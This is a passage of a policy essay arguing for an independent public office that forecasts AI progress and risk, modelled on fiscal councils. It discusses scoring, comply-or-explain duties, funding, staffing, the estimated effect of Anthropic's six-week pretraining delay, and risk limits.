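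| Could AI cause a disaster? | Before 2029, will an AI-assisted attack cut off electricity to a million people for a day? |

Settling the second question requires inside data, since only about 12% of DeepMind's code changes met that standard in October 2026. To settle the last, someone must judge whether AI assisted the attack. A separate panel should settle such questions, because forecasters would otherwise be judging their own forecasts.

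The office would have to publish every forecast, its score and the date of every revision. It would also have to update its forecasts several times a year, because an annual outlook would miss jumps like the one on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

A measure also becomes less reliable once a rule depends on it, as happens with growth forecasts under fiscal rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help but warn that companies could game it. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and it would score badly at predicting ordinary text. An office could make this harder by using several measures and keeping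 some of its tests secret.

### Making companies and agencies respond

The Congress that closed the OTA kept the CBO. One likely reason is that Congress has to consider the CBO's cost estimates when it debates a bill, whereas nobody had to use an OTA report. An AI office that only published forecasts would be just as easy to ignore and to close.

A version of comply or explain could apply to companies. Anthropic already publishes risk reports, and METR has reviewed their conclusions about automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable to the August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe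 from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This resembles the European arrangement in which a council assesses the finance ministry's forecast, except that the company chooses whether to have a reviewer. Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company that used a more reassuring forecast than the office's would have to justify the difference in public. The duty would need to apply at a fixed occasion, which for fiscal councils is the budget. A natural occasion would be the risk assessment that Amodei's proposed law would require whenever a company starts training a leading model or using one internally.

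For government agencies, the duty could apply to their plans. Suppose the office gives a 70% chance that freely available models will match today's best hacking models within six months. The agency that protects power stations would have to prepare for that or explain why it expects something else. It might have a good reason, such as secret intelligence, and could give its explanation to a legislative committee in private.

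### Money and staff

To protect the institution from political pressure, Wallsten proposes funding it with an endowment that donors could not take back if they disliked the results. His $12 million annual budget would need an endowment of about $300 million if it spent 4% a year. He also wants the institution to be far from any political capital. He argues that neither a government nor a university would be a reliable host, because the US government changed the purpose of its AI Safety Institute within two years and Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

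A private body with an endowment would not normally have the power to demand data, and a public body with that power depends on politicians for money. One compromise would be to fund the office through a levy on large AI developers, at a rate set in law. The companies could not choose the amount or withhold it. The legislature could still repeal the levy, but it would have to do so openly.

At IFP's rate, an office with 50 technical staff, about as many people as the OBR employs, would cost $17.5 million a year before computing and contracts. Recruiting the staff would be harder than funding the office. Many of the people who understand advanced AI best work for AI companies, which offer salaries and shares that governments can't match. The independent groups also hire from these companies, and former OpenAI employees lead both METR and the AI Futures Project. According to Transformer, fellowships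 that place technologists in Congress have been criticized for their links to the industry.

If the office banned hiring from AI companies, few of its staff could interpret its data. A better rule would make new staff sell their shares in AI companies, publish their past employers, and stay out of forecasts about those employers for a year or two. Staff who left would have to wait before joining a company whose secrets they had seen. Each restriction would put off some good candidates, so the pay would have to be higher. Britain has already exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay.

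An office could also hire forecasters with no background in AI and have specialists advise them. This would reduce the conflict of interest but might make the forecasts somewhat less accurate, since in the 2022 tournament the experts made smaller errors on AI than the superforecasters did.

### What a six-week training delay is worth

An AI office could also do something like a fiscal council's policy costing, but it might express the result in days of delay or in reduced risk instead of money.

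Amodei called for slower AI development in September, and on 30 November 2026 he revealed a delay at his own company (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects it from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

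The next day the AI Futures Project published its own estimates of how much time this and other measures would gain, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
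| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic is experimenting with the 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low.

The project uses a computer model that it described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and has revised since. In outline, it works like this:

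1. The forecasters estimate how much "effective compute" an AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.
2. They project how fast computing power and the number of human researchers will grow.
3. They estimate how much automated coding speeds up research. The gain is limited, because experiments also need computing power.
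4. They estimate how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. When it matches the best human researcher, AI can do all the research.
5. From then on, each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, unless new ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.
6. They run the model many times with different inputs and take the median date for each milestone.

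A costing compares the dates with and without the measure. Its result depends on inputs that the project acknowledges come only partly from data, the rest being "intuitive guesses". The first step originally relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, and switched to a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Suppose AI makes programmers four times as fast, and replacing them corresponds to making them 20 times as fast. The extra speed must then grow from three to 19 times the original speed. This takes about 13 months if the extra speed doubles every five months, but only about nine if it doubles every three and a half.

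The training delay has such a small estimated effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. A calculation much cruder than the project's model gives a result of about the same size. Suppose the next model would make research 5% faster than the current one. In 42 days with the current model, Anthropic's researchers do what would take them 40 days with the new one, so they lose two days. If the new model would make research 20% faster, they lose seven days. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, and each delay slows the work on the model after it.

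Amodei's description, "very substantial", and the project's figure of 2–3 days are compatible, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival while hardly changing when the industry reaches a dangerous capability.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. These results are close to Lifland's, but they come from the AI Futures Project's own model, so they confirm the arithmetic more than the assumptions.

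Those assumptions can matter a great deal. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing a single input in an earlier version of the project's model could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. An estimate of how much a policy changes the date is usually steadier than the forecast itself, because some errors affect the dates both with and without the policy and cancel out. But they don't cancel completely, because how much is lost by waiting depends on how fast AI is improving.

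A different theory could also rank the measures differently. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. If the time horizon normally doubles every seven months, an eightfold increase would then take 42 months instead of 21. A lasting limit on computing power would therefore be far more effective than a short training delay. The model assumes that software cannot keep improving rapidly without more computing power, which is one of the main points in dispute.

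With access to Anthropic's data, a public office could replace several of the guesses. It could find out how the company used the computing power that the delay freed. If that power went to experiments, the delay might have set progress back by even less than two days. The office could check the internal training schedule to see whether the run would really have started in November. It could measure how much a new model helps researchers by giving the model to a random half of them for a few weeks. It could also estimate how competitors would react, which no single company has the data to do.

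A public office could also assess the benefits. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and the number of days gained doesn't measure either. If six weeks of work made it much harder for a foreign government to steal the next model, that could be worth more than the 2–3 days. The AI Futures Project also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so a low estimate of a mild measure's effect supports its case for a stronger one. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but people who disagree with the project would find it easier to believe an office barred by law from recommending policies.

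Nobody can score the 2–3 day estimate directly, because nobody will see what would have happened without the delay. Most policy costings in budgets have the same problem. Outsiders could still score the inputs, such as when the new model finishes training and how much it speeds up research.

### Risks too rare to score

For capability forecasts, the office could build up a record within a few years. For catastrophes it could not, because they are too rare.

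A partial solution is to divide the risk into steps. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a freely available model will be able to find serious flaws in power-grid software next year, a 20% chance that a capable group will then try to use it, and a 10% chance that the attempt will succeed. The risk of a successful attack is then 1%. Testing can settle the first step within a year, and police and intelligence agencies may learn about the second. The last step will remain mostly guesswork, but readers will know which part of the disagreement evidence can resolve. As the 2022 tournament suggested, a good record on the early steps would not prove good judgement about the last one.

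Some proposals would nevertheless make rules depend on such numbers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the government might eventually allow companies to run no more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month, with several outside assessors estimating the risk. That limit would allow a risk of about 11% over a year. If one assessor put the monthly risk at 0.5% and another at 2%, the company could continue under the first estimate but would have to stop under the second, and nobody could use past records to tell which was right. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best regime in principle but concede that risk assessment is subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could abuse it. They would start with limits on how companies use their computing power, which auditors can check.

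### Secrecy and racing

Unlike a budget forecaster, an AI forecaster often can't publish its reasoning in full. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose when a redaction affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

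Publishing totals for the whole industry, as the Energy Information Administration does, would work less well for AI because it has so few leading companies. If only two companies report their computing power, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn its competitor's. The office could instead publish ranges, or wait a year, by which time the figures would have lost most of their commercial value.

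An office that gives probabilities for public events can earn trust over time even if it keeps its reasons secret, because outsiders need only the probability and the outcome to score a forecast. They can't score forecasts of events that happen only inside a company, such as the automation of its research, because they can't see the outcome. For these, legislators from both parties, with their own technical advisers, could inspect the evidence in private.

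Another objection is that a trusted forecast of powerful AI would make companies and governments race to build it first. The objection has some historical support. In the late 1950s, American politicians and air force officers warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the warnings helped justify a large American build-up. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet bases, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers.

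The episode also supports the other side, because the false forecast encouraged the race and better data exposed the error. AI companies already race based on their own private estimates, and groups such as the AI Futures Project publish forecasts of very rapid progress. An official forecast would intensify the race most if it persuaded a government that had not been paying attention. It would add less if the office predicted when the industry would reach a capability without naming the leading company or describing its methods.

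### One office or several

A single official forecast can hide disagreement. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model that distinguishes doing well on a measurable test from producing something of real value. If AI gets better at judging real value as quickly as at choosing experiments, the variant predicts that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If its judgment of real value improves at a sixth of that speed, the predicted date is February 2029. A sole official forecaster would have to choose an assumption, and many readers would see only the resulting date.

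Other forecasters might then move towards the official figure, as the European Commission and the OECD moved towards finance ministries' figures. They would have more reason to do so if only the official forecaster had inside information.

The office could reduce this problem by publishing each staff member's forecast, to show where they disagree, along with forecasts from outsiders who had seen the same data. The AI Futures Project's members publish individual forecasts. In November 2026, they gave chances of between 35% and 65% that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

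Several competing offices would help more than one, since their median forecast would probably be more accurate than most individual ones and a gap between them could reveal bias. But they help only if they forecast independently. For example, Gould and Bostock's estimate and ronbodkin's both start from the AI Futures Project's model, so the three together provide less evidence than three separate models would.

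Competition also makes it easier to choose a convenient forecast. Suppose three offices put the chance of a dangerous capability within two years at 10%, 30% and 60%. A company that wants lighter rules will quote the first, and a campaigner for a pause will quote the last. A comply-or-explain duty would become meaningless if a company could comply with whichever forecast it preferred, so the duty would have to refer to one figure, such as the median.

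Sharing access to data among several bodies is harder than sharing the work of forecasting. Each additional body with access to unreleased models increases the risk that someone will steal or leak them, and companies would resist answering the same questions repeatedly. One public body could therefore collect the data and publish as much of it as possible, and several teams, including at least one made up of known sceptics, could make their own forecasts from it. A few outsiders could work with the confidential data on the public body's premises, as academics in many countries already do with tax and census records.

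This arrangement would still apply only within national borders. A British office could not compel an American company to hand over its test results, and Chinese companies would not answer to either government. Britain's AI Security Institute already depends on American cooperation, so a British forecasting office would probably need an agreement with Washington to see much more than the public can.
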